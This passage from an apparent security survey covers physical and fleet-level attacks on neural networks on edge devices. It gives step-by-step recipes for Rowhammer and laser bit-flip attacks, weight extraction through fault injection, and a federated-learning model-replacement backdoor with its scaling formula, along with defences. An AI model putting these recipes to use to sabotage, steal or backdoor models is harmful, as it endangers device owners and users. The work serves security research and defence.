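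To detect such changes, the chip can store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that depends on a secret key, with each block of data. An attacker could still put back an old block together with its old hash, so the hash must also include a counter. Tracking these counters adds major overhead on ordinary processors. Lee and colleagues report that it is much simpler on accelerators, because their fixed schedule determines when each block changes.

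The hashes also add traffic. To check one byte, the chip must fetch the whole block that the hash covers, and the pieces in which one layer writes its output often differ in shape from those the next layer reads. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, choosing the blocks well improved performance by up to 33%. These defenses do not prevent an attacker from flooding the bus to delay the device.

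### Hiding the traffic

Oblivious RAM, a technique that constantly moves data around in memory, hides which addresses a program really uses. According to Hu and colleagues, it needs up to ten times the memory bandwidth. Isakov and colleagues say that the timing of the accesses would still reveal how the layers connect, so the device also has to fetch weights early or make fake accesses.

Fake accesses work only if they form a convincing pattern. When Hu and colleagues added 30% random noise to the volumes, their attack's error rate only rose from 0.08 to 0.16. In the example above, a designer could add 57,344 bytes of fake weight reads to make the 3×3 filter look like a 4×4 one, which would increase the layer's traffic by only 8%. But a real 4×4 layer would take 1.8 times as long as the 3×3 layer, so the attacker would notice the mismatch unless the device also slowed down.

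Lee and colleagues describe other ways to mislead the attacker, such as mixing the memory accesses of neighbouring layers, splitting one layer into several, or keeping part of a layer's output on the chip. In the studies they review, attackers reconstructed the wrong architecture and their copies were less accurate. These defences make an attack harder but don't provide the guarantee that Oblivious RAM provides for addresses.

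### Removing the bus, and protecting the host

Placing memory inside the processor's package removes the exposed bus, so an attacker can't use it to read addresses or tamper with data. A network small enough to fit in the accelerator's own memory gets much of the same protection after start-up.

Neither measure rules out a cold-boot attack on the host. Won and colleagues note that an attacker who can't remove a memory chip can still exploit the device's start-up process to make the processor read out the memory. They recommend start-up code that clears the memory first, though a skilled attacker may be able to disable it. A device that runs only software signed by its manufacturer would also reject the swapped card, unless the attacker bypasses the signature check, for instance by disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment.

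Intel responded to DeepFreeze by recommending a trusted execution environment. If the environment encrypts the memory and the chip creates a new key at every start, the frozen data are useless after a restart. Won and colleagues object that cheap hosts don't always have such an environment. Where they do, the designer should check whether its protection extends to the accelerator. If the host decrypts the model safely but then sends it over an unprotected wire, the attacker can still use the simplest attack, which is to read the model from the wire.

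## How do induced faults change what a network does?

An attacker who flips a few bits in a network's parameters can make the network useless, steer its answers or plant a hidden trigger. Fault injection means deliberately causing such hardware errors while a device is running. An attacker with access to the memory bus can alter data directly, but most published fault attacks cause errors in the memory or the chip itself, and some require only a program running on the same machine.

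### Why random errors do little

A chip usually stores an 8-bit weight as eight bits, b₇ to b₀, with the value

w = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀.

The weight 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit gives 2. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1 = −125. If one step stands for 0.001, flipping the top bit changes the weight from 0.003 to −0.125, almost the most negative value the format allows.

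Even such errors are usually harmless. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, and the network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. One bit in eight is a top bit, so about 12 of those flips probably changed a weight by 128, as in the change from 3 to −125. But a single wrong weight adds only one wrong product to a sum that may have thousands of terms, so the correct class often still gets the highest score.

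Quantisation also helps, because it limits how large a weight can become. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight made a floating-point ResNet-18 fail.

### Searching for the most damaging bits

To break a quantised network with few flips, the attacker has to find the right ones. The Bit-Flip Attack uses the gradient, as the recipe for adversarial examples does, but applies it to the stored bits instead of the pixels:

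1. The attacker runs a small batch of pictures through the network and calculates how strongly each bit affects the loss. He doesn't need the correct labels, because he uses the undamaged network's answers.
2. In each layer, he picks the bit with the strongest effect, flips it, measures the loss and flips it back.
3. He compares the layers and permanently flips the bit that raised the loss most.
4. He repeats the search on the damaged network until it does no better than guessing.

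Suppose the gradient for the weight in the example is −5, so the loss rises by 5 for every unit the weight falls. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 0.128 and should raise the loss by 0.64. Flipping the lowest bit should raise it by only 0.005. These estimates assume that the loss changes linearly with the weight, which is doubtful for a change as large as 0.128, so the attacker measures the actual loss in the second step.

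Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits did much less damage. The attack on ResNet-50 took only 11 flips. The effect also depends on the layer. In VGG-16, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%.

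Rakin and colleagues simulated these bit flips and assumed that the attacker could flip any bit. Their attacker also knows all the weights, so the attack may first require model extraction.

### Flipping bits from a program

Rowhammer can cause bit flips in real memory. Repeatedly reading a DRAM row makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and a weak cell can then lose its bit before the next refresh. Weak cells stay in the same places, so an attacker can look for them in his own program's memory, then get the operating system to reuse that memory for the network.

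In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) flipped bits in the DDR3 memory of a computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor. With 2 to 24 flips, they reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. The final stage took less than ten minutes each time, after hours of preparation. They searched only among bits that the memory could flip, which may be why ResNet-50 took 23 flips instead of 11.

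The memory module was very vulnerable, with about 600,000 weak cells. When Yao and colleagues restricted the attack to 0.1% of those cells, it missed its target on two of four networks. Extra flips also made the chosen ones less damaging.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in a separate graphics card's own memory. They found only eight flips on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card, and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. Two of the eight hit the top exponent bit of 16-bit floating-point weights. The attacker shifted the network's position in memory at random rather than choosing a weight, so the same weak cell damaged a different weight each time. In the best of 50 attempts, one flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

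The chance that a random bit flip damages a network depends on the number format, and an 8-bit network would resist a single flip far better. But flips on graphics cards are no longer rare. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of flips on the A6000 from 16 per gigabyte to about 114,000, and found about 378,000 per gigabyte on an A5000. Neither card is an edge device. According to *GPUHammer*, researchers have also used Rowhammer on phones, but to gain control of the system rather than to damage a network.

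### An attack that needs only the architecture

Flipping a specific bit is difficult in memory with few weak cells. Suppose that one cell in 100 million is weak and the attacker has tested 1 gigabyte, which is 262,144 pages of 4 KB. The chance that at least one page has a weak cell at the position the attacker needs is about 0.26%, and most attacks need several such matches.

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by accepting a flip anywhere in the biases, which 8-bit networks usually store at 32 bits. In the same memory, this raises the chance of at least one useful flip to about 95% or more.

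The step size of a bias is the product of the weights' step size and the inputs' step size. If these are 0.001 and 0.02, the bias has a step size of 0.00002. Flipping its bit 20 changes the bias by about 21, and flipping bit 30 changes it by about 21,000. The worst flip in a weight changes the weight by only 0.128. The network adds the bias to every output of a channel, so the whole channel sticks at its highest or lowest value whatever the picture shows. The attacker can find the biases from the architecture alone, without weights, gradients or pictures.

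Their test machine was an Intel desktop whose memory had a built-in defence against Rowhammer. The table compares the results with those of the two earlier attacks on real hardware. The flip counts for Abumandour and colleagues are averages, and their final accuracies are medians.

| Attack | Memory | Network | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
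| Yao and colleagues | DDR3 in a PC | MobileNet-V2 | 2 | 72.0% | 0.19% | Weights, sample pictures |
| Yao and colleagues | DDR3 in a PC | ResNet-50 | 23 | 75.6% | 0.17% | Weights, sample pictures |
| *GPUHammer* | GDDR6 on an RTX A6000 | ResNet-50, 16-bit | 1 | 80.3% | 0.08% | No weight values |
| Abumandour and colleagues | Main memory of a desktop | ResNet-50 | 9.7 | 96.1% | 21.6% | Architecture |
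| Abumandour and colleagues | Main memory of a desktop | Small MobileNetV1 | 3.9 | 85.4% | 52.8% | Architecture |

The last network has 211,000 parameters and decides whether a picture contains a person, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Doorbell cameras perform this task, but here the network ran on a desktop processor. The same attack lowered the accuracy of four language models on a multiple-choice test to the level of guessing.

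Retraining the network on new data makes the attacker's list of chosen bits out of date, but it doesn't move the biases. When Abumandour and colleagues simulated up to four flips after each round of training, four of six image and speech networks always dropped to chance accuracy. The two larger ResNets partly recovered between flips. Rowhammer can't reach biases that an accelerator keeps in its own memory, so the attack is a greater threat to networks running on a phone's or camera's main processor.

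### Electromagnetic pulses next to the chip

An attacker who holds the device can cause faults in an accelerator without running a program on it. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Bhasin, Jap and colleagues used a small coil to send electromagnetic pulses into the accelerator chip. They removed the stick's plastic case but didn't open the chip's package. They targeted a small digit classifier and counted any wrong answer as a success.

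Bhasin and colleagues injected about 10 million faults, and most of the resulting faults were system failures, such as a crash or a model that wouldn't load. They then took settings that had produced wrong answers and repeated them 100 times. The network misclassified the picture in 21% of these trials, the system failed in 32%, and the other 47% produced no successful fault. If the trials are independent, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 40% chance (21 out of 53) of getting a wrong answer before a failure.

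The wrong answers came either from large jumps in a few values in a late layer, for example from −1.5 to 2,046, or from changes averaging about 1 across many values in an earlier layer. Some pulses altered around 300 values in the first layer so slightly that the later layers absorbed the error, much as they absorb random bit flips.

This is good evidence that pulses can make a commercial edge accelerator give wrong answers, but not that an attacker can choose the answer. The host's software started each inference at a slightly different moment, so Bhasin and colleagues couldn't time the pulses precisely and used bursts of 50 to cover the whole run. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) lists what the experiment left open, including other network designs, temperature, day-to-day variation and whether a fault outlasts the disturbed inference. The last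 point matters most in practice, because an attacker could induce a fault that stays in memory hours before the burglar arrives, instead of having to time it to the arrival.

### Glitches in the power supply and clock

A digital circuit must finish each calculation before the next clock tick. A brief drop in supply voltage slows the circuit, and a clock glitch makes a tick come early. In both cases, the chip may store an unfinished result. According to *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026), voltage glitches can make a processor skip instructions, corrupt its data or bypass its security checks.

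*DeepStrike* (2021) applied power glitches to an accelerator on an FPGA board and significantly lowered its accuracy on handwritten digits. The attacker had a circuit on the same FPGA and didn't need the details of the network. They could time the glitches to particular layers by following the voltage fluctuations the accelerator caused. Like Meyers's voltage sensors, this attack needs a shared FPGA. A camera's owner would instead attach a glitching tool to the circuit board.

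*BarkBeetle* (2025) used such a tool on a microcontroller, the RP2350, but the model was a decision tree and the researchers had switched off the chip's glitch detector. They describe voltage glitching as probabilistic and limited in precision. *AFarePart* (2025) assumes in its design that voltage glitches threaten the buffers and arithmetic units of edge accelerators, but does not measure this. Attacks on commercial accelerators are therefore plausible, but the evidence is weaker for voltage glitches than for electromagnetic pulses.

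### Collapse, a chosen answer or a hidden trigger

Most of these attacks make accuracy collapse. This is the easiest effect to achieve and to notice, since the owner of a camera that reports people at random will see the problem within a day.

An attacker may want a specific wrong answer, such as a burglar who wants a camera to report an empty doorstep. Yao and colleagues came close to this by flipping 18 bits in ResNet-20, after which the network put 99.63% of all test pictures into one class. The attacker chose the class by using only pictures of that class in the search for bits to flip, and also needed the network's weights. Abumandour and colleagues describe other attacks that change the answer for specific inputs and preserve accuracy on the rest, so ordinary use is less likely to reveal them.

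A backdoor changes a network's answers when the input contains a hidden trigger and leaves its other answers intact. *TBT* (2019) introduced a way to add a backdoor to a deployed network by flipping several bits in memory. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, report the first complete attack of this kind on real hardware. They designed the trigger pattern and the bit flips together, taking into account which bits Rowhammer can flip.

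A more recent method, OneFlip, needs to flip only one bit in the whole network, according to *ROBBIN* (2026), but the attacker must know the weights to choose that bit. *ROBBIN* cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of vulnerable memory cells. At that rate, an attacker would have to test about 2,000 pages, or 8 MB, to find one with a weak cell in the right position, which is easy. Flipping only that cell is harder, because a page has 32,768 bits and would contain about 16 weak cells, so hammering may flip the other 15 too. In a 32-bit floating-point network, one stray flip in an exponent can ruin the accuracy and reveal the attack. Yao and colleagues suppressed stray flips by controlling the data in the neighbouring rows.

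*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) studies backdoors that a physical fault triggers in embedded networks, so the trigger doesn't have to be visible to the camera.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data, usually enough to correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. *GPUHammer* reports that on the A6000, error correction takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine learning programs by 3 to 10%. It would have stopped the attack in that paper, which never flipped more than one bit in a block.

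GPUThor got past the same protection. On four types of card, Lin and colleagues found 387 cases of two flips in one 16-byte block and two cases of three flips. Three flips can cause the memory to "correct" the wrong bit, so the corrupted data pass unnoticed. Two flips trigger an alarm, and the card then stops until someone resets it. This happened about once an hour on the A6000, and an attacker can use it to deny service. The card keeps using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before it stops, which is long enough for a fast network to classify a picture.

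Error correction is still useful because it corrects most silent errors or makes them visible. Rakin and colleagues point out that small devices normally lack effective checks on their data.

### Checksums

A device can also add up its weights in groups when it loads the network and check the sums later. A group containing 3, 10 and −4 sums to 9. After the flip from 3 to −125, the sum is −119, and the device can reload the group from flash. However, an attacker can easily evade this check by also flipping the top bit of −4, which turns it into 124 and brings the sum back to 9. The keyed hashes that detect changes on the memory bus would prevent the attacker from choosing such pairs of flips.

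Checking every weight takes time. For ResNet-50, reading the weights at 1 gigabyte a second would use 25 of the 33 milliseconds available for each camera frame. Designers therefore protect the parts that an attacker would find with a gradient search. Abumandour and colleagues describe one defence that guards the top bits of 8-bit weights and another that checks the layers most exposed to such a search. Their own attack avoids both by flipping bits in the biases. Checksums could still catch these flips if they covered the biases too, which should add little time because biases take up so little memory.

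A checksum on stored weights can't detect a pulse or glitch that disturbs only the arithmetic.

### Redundancy

Running the network twice and comparing the answers catches many short-lived faults but doubles the computation. DeepDyve needs less computation because it adds a small second network and reruns the main network only when their answers differ. In tests by Abumandour and colleagues, the second network was half the size of the main one and raised a false alarm on 9% of inputs. If computation is proportional to network size, each picture takes about 1.6 times as much computation as running the main network once (1 + 0.5 + 0.09).

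After 20 bit flips in each network, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs but couldn't restore the correct answers, because it reran the network with the same damaged parameters. The flags are still useful if the device responds by reloading the network.

Building redundancy into the network itself helped less. Yao and colleagues doubled the width of ResNet-20, which roughly quadruples its weights, and 30 flips still reduced its accuracy to 14%.

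### Clipping

Weight clipping forces every weight back into the range it had after training. It works well for floating-point networks, where a faulty weight of 32,768 is far outside that range. In an 8-bit network, a faulty weight of −125 may be within the range, in which case clipping won't catch it.

Ranger, a related defence, limits activations to the largest values seen on training data. It made no difference to the attack on biases, because 8-bit networks already limit activations to nearly the same range, and the attack works by holding a channel at that limit. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded at least 96.8% of the time on the other five networks.

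Storing each weight as a single bit limits the damage further. In one study that Abumandour and colleagues cite, this raised the average number of bit flips needed to attack ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. The biases again stay at high precision, because reducing them to one bit would lower accuracy too much.

### Preventing the fault

Keeping different programs' data physically apart in memory would stop one program from using Rowhammer against another, whatever the network's design. One such system takes up 7.2% of memory on average. Yao and colleagues suggest locking the most vulnerable layers into the processor's cache, which Rowhammer can't reach, but because of the attack on biases, the designer must lock those in too.

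These measures don't protect against a pulse or glitch. To counter those, a chip needs a detector that stops or restarts the computation when it senses a disturbance. Random delays also make it harder for an attacker to time the fault, as the unsteady timing did on the Neural Compute Stick 2. But they conflict with the fixed schedule that many accelerators depend on, and the designer has to allow time for the longest delay in every frame.

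## What does opening the chip add?

Opening a chip lets an attacker target single bits and wires instead of measuring or disturbing the whole chip from outside. It also exposes data that the device decrypts only inside the chip. Researchers have used lasers on opened chips to change a network's answers and to recover some of its weights. No one appears to have published a case of reading a network directly from a chip's wires or memory cells.

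### Techniques and what they need

| Technique | What the attacker can do | Equipment | Effect on the chip | Published use on a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser faults | Change a bit or make a processor skip an instruction | Infrared laser, microscope, motorised stage, precise timing | Usually keeps working | Yes |
| Optical probing | Read a signal from reflected laser light | Laser microscope with a light detector | Usually keeps working | None known |
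| Microprobing | Read or drive an internal wire with a needle | Probe station | Easily damaged | None known |
| Imaging | See the circuit's layout and the contents of read-only memory | Chemicals or polishing tools, electron microscope | Often destroyed | None known |
| SRAM retention | Read on-chip memory after power-off | Control of the supply voltages | Usually keeps working | None known |

Attackers usually start by removing the chip's package. They often work from the back of the chip, because metal wiring covers the front and infrared light passes through silicon. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) opened a microcontroller this way, but leftover plastic still blocked their laser in a few places.

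Chips in flip-chip packages need much less preparation because they lie face down, with their backs on top. In *FaultyGarble*, Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues removed the fan and heat spreader from an FPGA board and could then aim a laser at the bare silicon.

A laser attack also takes practice. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has a second, identical device on which to map the memory. The attacker therefore needs at least two devices, plus replacements for any ruined during opening. Imaging by removing layers destroys at least one chip, and an attacker who wants to attack a working device after learning the layout needs another.

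### DeepLaser

*DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) describes what the researchers believed was the first physical fault attack on a neural network. They opened an ATmega328P, the 8-bit chip on the Arduino Uno, and fired a laser at it while it ran a small random network with 12 hidden neurons. The laser affected the program only in an area of about 50 by 70 micrometres, roughly 1/2,600 of the chip. The chip sent a signal when an activation function began, and the researchers varied the delay between that signal and the laser pulse until they had targeted every instruction.

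A single pulse could make the processor skip one instruction, with a different effect on each function:

- ReLU: the program normally jumps over the lines that set a neuron's output to zero. Without the jump, the output is zero whatever the input.
- Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x): the processor skips the minus sign. For x = 2, the output falls from 0.88 to 0.12.
- Hyperbolic tangent: the processor again skips a minus sign, so the output changes sign.
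- Softmax, which turns the last layer's scores into probabilities: the network gave either no output or invalid values.

Breier and colleagues tested the attack on full digit classifiers only in simulation. They applied these faults to random neurons in the last of four hidden layers, which had between 15 and 80 neurons. To change the classifier's answer more than half the time, they had to disturb at least half the layer's neurons when these used sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, and three quarters when they used ReLU. In a layer of 80 ReLU neurons, that would take 60 well-timed pulses during one inference.

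In *DeepLaser*, Breier and colleagues only suggested flipping high-order bits in the last layer so that one class dominates, although Isakov and colleagues describe the paper as doing this. Breier and colleagues calculated that flipping one exponent bit would turn a score of 2.43 into 622.08, which would almost certainly make that class win. On the hardware, they never got a valid wrong answer by attacking softmax.

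### Changing weights as the chip reads them

Microcontrollers usually store weights in flash on the chip. When the processor reads a flash cell, the size of the current determines whether the bit reads as 0 or 1. A laser pulse adds current, so a 0 reads as 1, while a 1 stays the same. The stored copy doesn't change, so a checksum calculated later would still match.

In 2021, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues moved a laser spot across the flash memory of a 32-bit Cortex-M3 microcontroller and set each of a word's 32 bits to 1 in turn. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, then attacked a neural network on the same kind of chip. Each word held four 8-bit weights, so one laser position could set the same bit in every fourth weight. Dumont, Hector and colleagues used a bit-flip search, limited to changes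 from 0 to 1, to choose which weights to hit, and timed the laser pulses to hit them.

The network was a digit classifier with 620 parameters. Changing five bits cut its accuracy from 92% to 39%, and changing ten cut it to 25%. Further faults had no effect. The researchers knew all the weights and had added a timing signal to the program. They present the work as a method for security testing, and testing laboratories already use lasers in this way.

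*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) lists physical fault attacks, and every laser attack in its list targets a microcontroller. These attacks are therefore good evidence about small sensors that run a network on a microcontroller, but weak evidence about dedicated accelerators.

### Learning weights from faults

The same laser can help an attacker steal the network. In the safe-error attack by Hector and colleagues, the attacker sets one bit of a weight to 1 and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the bit was 0. If it doesn't, either the bit was already 1 or the change was too small to matter for that input.

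How much the attacker learns depends heavily on the input. When an 8-bit network is certain, it gives one class the full score of 127 and the others zero, and rounding hides small changes. In a simulated digit classifier, inputs on which the network was undecided revealed 64 times as many bits on average. The attacker can find such inputs without knowing the weights, by repeatedly varying random inputs and keeping those with the most useful scores.

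If setting one bit of a weight to 1 changes the output, an attacker can also infer the bits above it. For example, the weight 125 is 01111101 in binary. If setting the second-lowest bit changes the output, that bit was 0, and the weight changed by only 2. Changing any higher bit from 0 to 1 would change the weight by more and should also affect the output, so the higher bits that had no effect when set were probably already 1.

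Hector and colleagues simulated this attack on a convolutional network with about 89,000 weights and recovered 90% of the top bits using 1,500 inputs. They then trained a copy with 8% of the original training data, keeping each weight within the range that its known bits allowed. The copy was 75.3% accurate, compared with 79.4% for the original, and the two gave the same answer for 85.6% of test pictures. Adversarial examples made on the copy reduced the original's accuracy to 1.8%.

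On a real chip, they attacked the 620-parameter digit classifier and recovered 90% of the top bits in three hours, using 15 inputs. They again knew the weights and used a timing signal. The attack needs one run of the network for each bit and each input:

15 inputs × 4,960 bits × 0.15 seconds ≈ 3 hours.

At the same speed, testing every bit of the convolutional network with 1,500 inputs would take about five years. With 150 inputs it would take six months and yield 80% of the top bits, which gave a copy with 69.4% accuracy in the simulation.

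A developer can slow the attack further by multiplying some of the network's internal values by random factors between 0.9 and 1. The output then varies from run to run, so the attacker can't tell from a single run whether a fault changed it. This lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The attacker can average out the variation, but Hector and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 1,000 runs per input, which would lengthen the attack from three hours to about four months.

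*SNIFF* describes an attack meant to recover exact weights rather than just their top bits. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes a neuron's sum by 2wx, so an attacker who knows the input x can calculate w. According to Hector and colleagues, the attack recovers only the last layer, assumes the attacker already knows the others, and was only simulated.

### Reading the chip directly

Microprobing should be a very efficient way to steal a network that the chip stores in encrypted form. Suppose the decrypted weights cross an internal bus with 64 wires, and the attacker can read one wire at a time. The weights are the same in every run, so 64 runs would give him the whole network. He would still have to find the bus and place the probe needle without breaking anything.

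As in 2019, there seems to be no published microprobing attack on a neural network accelerator, and no one appears to have used optical probing or imaging to steal or decrypt a model. The University of Florida's *Lecture 19 Optical Inspection Applications* (2021) shows how to locate the processor cores on an Nvidia AI chip, which would be an early step in such an attack.

Results on other chips suggest that direct reading would work:

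- Optical probing relies on the fact that the voltage in a transistor slightly changes how it reflects light. Researchers have used it to read whole encryption keys from FPGAs, even when masking protected the keys against power analysis. *FEAL* (2026) describes using it to observe a processor's instructions as they run.
- *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* describes an attack on the battery-powered memory in which an FPGA keeps its decryption key. If the encrypted design includes a network's weights, the same key would decrypt them.
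- *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) presents laser probing of the circuits that drive wires between chips in one package. Moving memory into the processor's package therefore protects it from probes on the circuit board, but not necessarily from a laser.
- Some processors supply their SRAM separately from the rest of the chip. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that uses this separation to preserve the SRAM's contents, much as a cold-boot attack does with DRAM. In another attack, data stored in SRAM left a lasting imprint on the memory cells.

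Both SRAM attacks targeted general-purpose processors, but Lee and colleagues think the attacks could also work on accelerators. An attacker who can control the power supply from the circuit board might not have to open the package for the retention attack.

Imaging the chip is a less direct way to get a network's weights, which are usually in flash or RAM, not in the circuit's layout. Researchers have used it to recover a chip's entire design, according to Lee and colleagues, but the layout mainly helps an attacker decide where to probe.

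Manufacturers sometimes build in another way to see inside a chip, a scan chain, which connects the chip's registers so that a tester can read them out one after another. Potluri and Aysu, in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, show that coarse access to the outputs of a network's non-linear layers is enough to steal the model. An attacker with a working scan chain would not need a laser or a needle, so manufacturers should disable scan access before sale.

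### Sensors, shields and keys from physical variation

A chip can carry light sensors that detect an opened package, or a mesh of fine wires that breaks when cut. A mesh over the front doesn't stop a laser from the back. Sensors also need power, so they can't react if the attacker opens the chip while it is off. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* proposes a low-cost circuit that protects the key memory even when the FPGA is off.

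A chip can also derive a key whenever it needs one instead of storing it. The key comes from physical properties that manufacturing differences make unique to each chip, such as the values its SRAM cells take at start-up. An attacker who opens the chip while it is off finds no stored key. But the key exists as bits while the chip uses it, so an attacker may still be able to read it with optical probing, which works on running chips.

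Isakov and colleagues describe an accelerator that uses such variation to disguise the weights in external memory. This takes less power than full encryption but is less secure. They also point out that designers of secure enclaves and accelerators usually assume nobody can probe the inside of the chip.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption removes that assumption, because the chip calculates with encrypted numbers and never decrypts them. In one simple type, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum: E(a) · E(b) = E(a + b). A device can therefore calculate a neuron's weighted sum without knowing the weights:

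E(w₁)^x₁ · E(w₂)^x₂ = E(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

With weights 3 and 2 and inputs 5 and 4, the result is E(23), the encrypted form of 3×5 + 2×4. A probe inside the chip would read only encrypted weights and results. ReLU is harder to compute because the device has to determine whether an encrypted number is negative. Some systems do this with extra rounds of communication.

Isakov and colleagues estimate that computing on encrypted numbers takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as normal computation. The slowdown would be greater for a device with an accelerator. An Edge TPU multiplies 8-bit numbers, and encrypted numbers are far longer, so the host processor would have to do the work. ResNet-50 takes 1.76 seconds per picture on the embedded processor in Coral's benchmark, so with encryption it would take between 3 and 29 minutes. The estimate is from 2019 and doesn't cover today's methods, but even if they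 were 100 times faster than its slow end, one picture would still take 18 seconds.

The answer is also encrypted. If only the developer has the key, the device must send the answer to the developer before anyone can use it. A device without a network connection can't do this, so it would have to hold the key itself, and an attacker could then look for the key. This is a problem for Isakov and colleagues' suggestion that local computation might still be worthwhile on such a device.

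### Garbled circuits

Garbled circuits let two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The developer turns the network into a circuit of simple logic gates and replaces 0 and 1 on every wire with two random labels. Each gate becomes a table of four encrypted entries. The device holds one label for each of the gate's input wires, so it can decrypt only one entry, which contains the label for the next gate. It receives the labels for the user's picture through a protocol that keeps the picture hidden from the developer.

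The tables are enormous. An 8-bit multiplication starts with 64 AND gates, one for each pair of bits. Even at an efficient 32 bytes per gate, ResNet-50's 3.9 billion multiplications would need about 8 terabytes of tables, and the developer must send new ones for every picture. One method avoids most of these tables by restricting the network's values to −1 and 1, so that multiplication needs only a type of gate that requires no table.

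Hashemi and colleagues showed that a laser can also defeat this protection in a design where the device runs the garbled network as a program on a simple processor. The attacker enters only zeros, so multiplying an input bit by a weight bit gives 0 AND w = 0. The laser then flips one bit of the instruction, which changes AND to XOR. Since 0 XOR w = w, the weight appears in the decrypted output.

They flipped this bit on an FPGA and recovered a weight from the last layer, but only simulated the attack on earlier layers. For a network with 100,480 parameters, they calculate that the full attack would take 100,480 queries and about twice as many faults. The usual checks in such protocols don't prevent the attack, because they detect a developer who sends a false circuit, not a user who injects faults into their own device.

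### Does computing on the device still make sense?

Opening the chip adds nothing for a camera at these prices. To keep the user's pictures private, the camera can send them encrypted to a server, which has a faster processor for the same calculation. To protect the model, the developer can keep it on a server, though users then have to send their data.

On the same embedded processor, a small network with a million multiply-accumulates would take only about half a millisecond. A slowdown of 1,000 times would raise this to half a second, which is acceptable for a medical sensor that reports once a minute, if it has the energy and a connection to whoever holds the key.

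## When does one device endanger the whole fleet?

An attack on one device can affect others if the devices train a network together, run the same network, depend on the same keys or servers, or accept connections from each other. Isakov and colleagues rank these wider effects as the most severe. Research on fleets of neural networks has focused on joint training, while documented incidents in products involve keys and servers.

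### Joint training

Federated learning lets many devices train one network without sending their users' data to a server. The server picks some devices and sends them the current network. Each device trains it further on its own data and returns the change in the weights. The server averages these changes, uses the average to update the network and starts another round. Google's Gboard keyboard uses a network trained this way to predict words.

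A device that trains its network on altered examples has little influence on the shared model, because averaging dilutes its contribution. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) presented a much stronger attack, model replacement, in which the attacker changes the weights that the device sends back.

Let G be the joint network's current weights, G′ the weights after the round, and Lᵢ the weights that device i returns. There are n devices in total, and the server selects m of them for the round. The server calculates

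G′ = G + (η/n) · Σ(Lᵢ − G),

where η controls how far each round moves the joint network. If η = n/m, G′ is simply the average of the returned networks.

The attacker wants G′ to equal X, a network of his own that contains a backdoor. Once training has nearly converged, the honest devices' changes are small and point in different directions, so they roughly cancel. Only the attacker's term remains:

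X − G ≈ (η/n) · (L − G), and therefore L ≈ G + (n/η) · (X − G).

He trains the backdoored network, takes its difference from the current one, and multiplies it by n/η before sending it.

Suppose a fleet has 20 cameras, the server selects 5 per round, and η is 4. The factor is 20/4 = 5. One weight is currently 0.50, and the attacker wants it to be 0.53. The four honest cameras return changes of 0.004, −0.003, 0.001 and −0.002, which add up to zero. The attacker returns 0.50 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.65, which makes the new weight 0.53. If he returned 0.53, the new weight would be only 0.506.

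The attacker doesn't have to know n or η, because he can raise the factor a little each time the server selects him and check how well the backdoor works. Even if the factor is too small, the backdoor works fairly well.

### How well the backdoor works and how long it lasts

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier with 100 participants and a word predictor with about 80,000, each representing one Reddit user. The factor was 100 in both cases. They made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and the word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Neither backdoor requires the attacker to alter the input later, so anyone's photo of a striped car triggers the first one.

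One malicious participant in one round raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without reducing the network's ordinary accuracy. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training. Even a poor backdoor, which made the network complete the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", remained effective for more than 20 rounds, which would be about three weeks in a fleet that trains once a night.

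Backdoors last longest if the attacker plants them late in training, when honest updates are small, and if honest participants rarely have similar data. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still lists limited persistence as a weakness of backdoor attacks. It also describes Chameleon, an attack designed to keep the backdoor working after the attacker's devices stop participating.

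### How many devices the attacker needs

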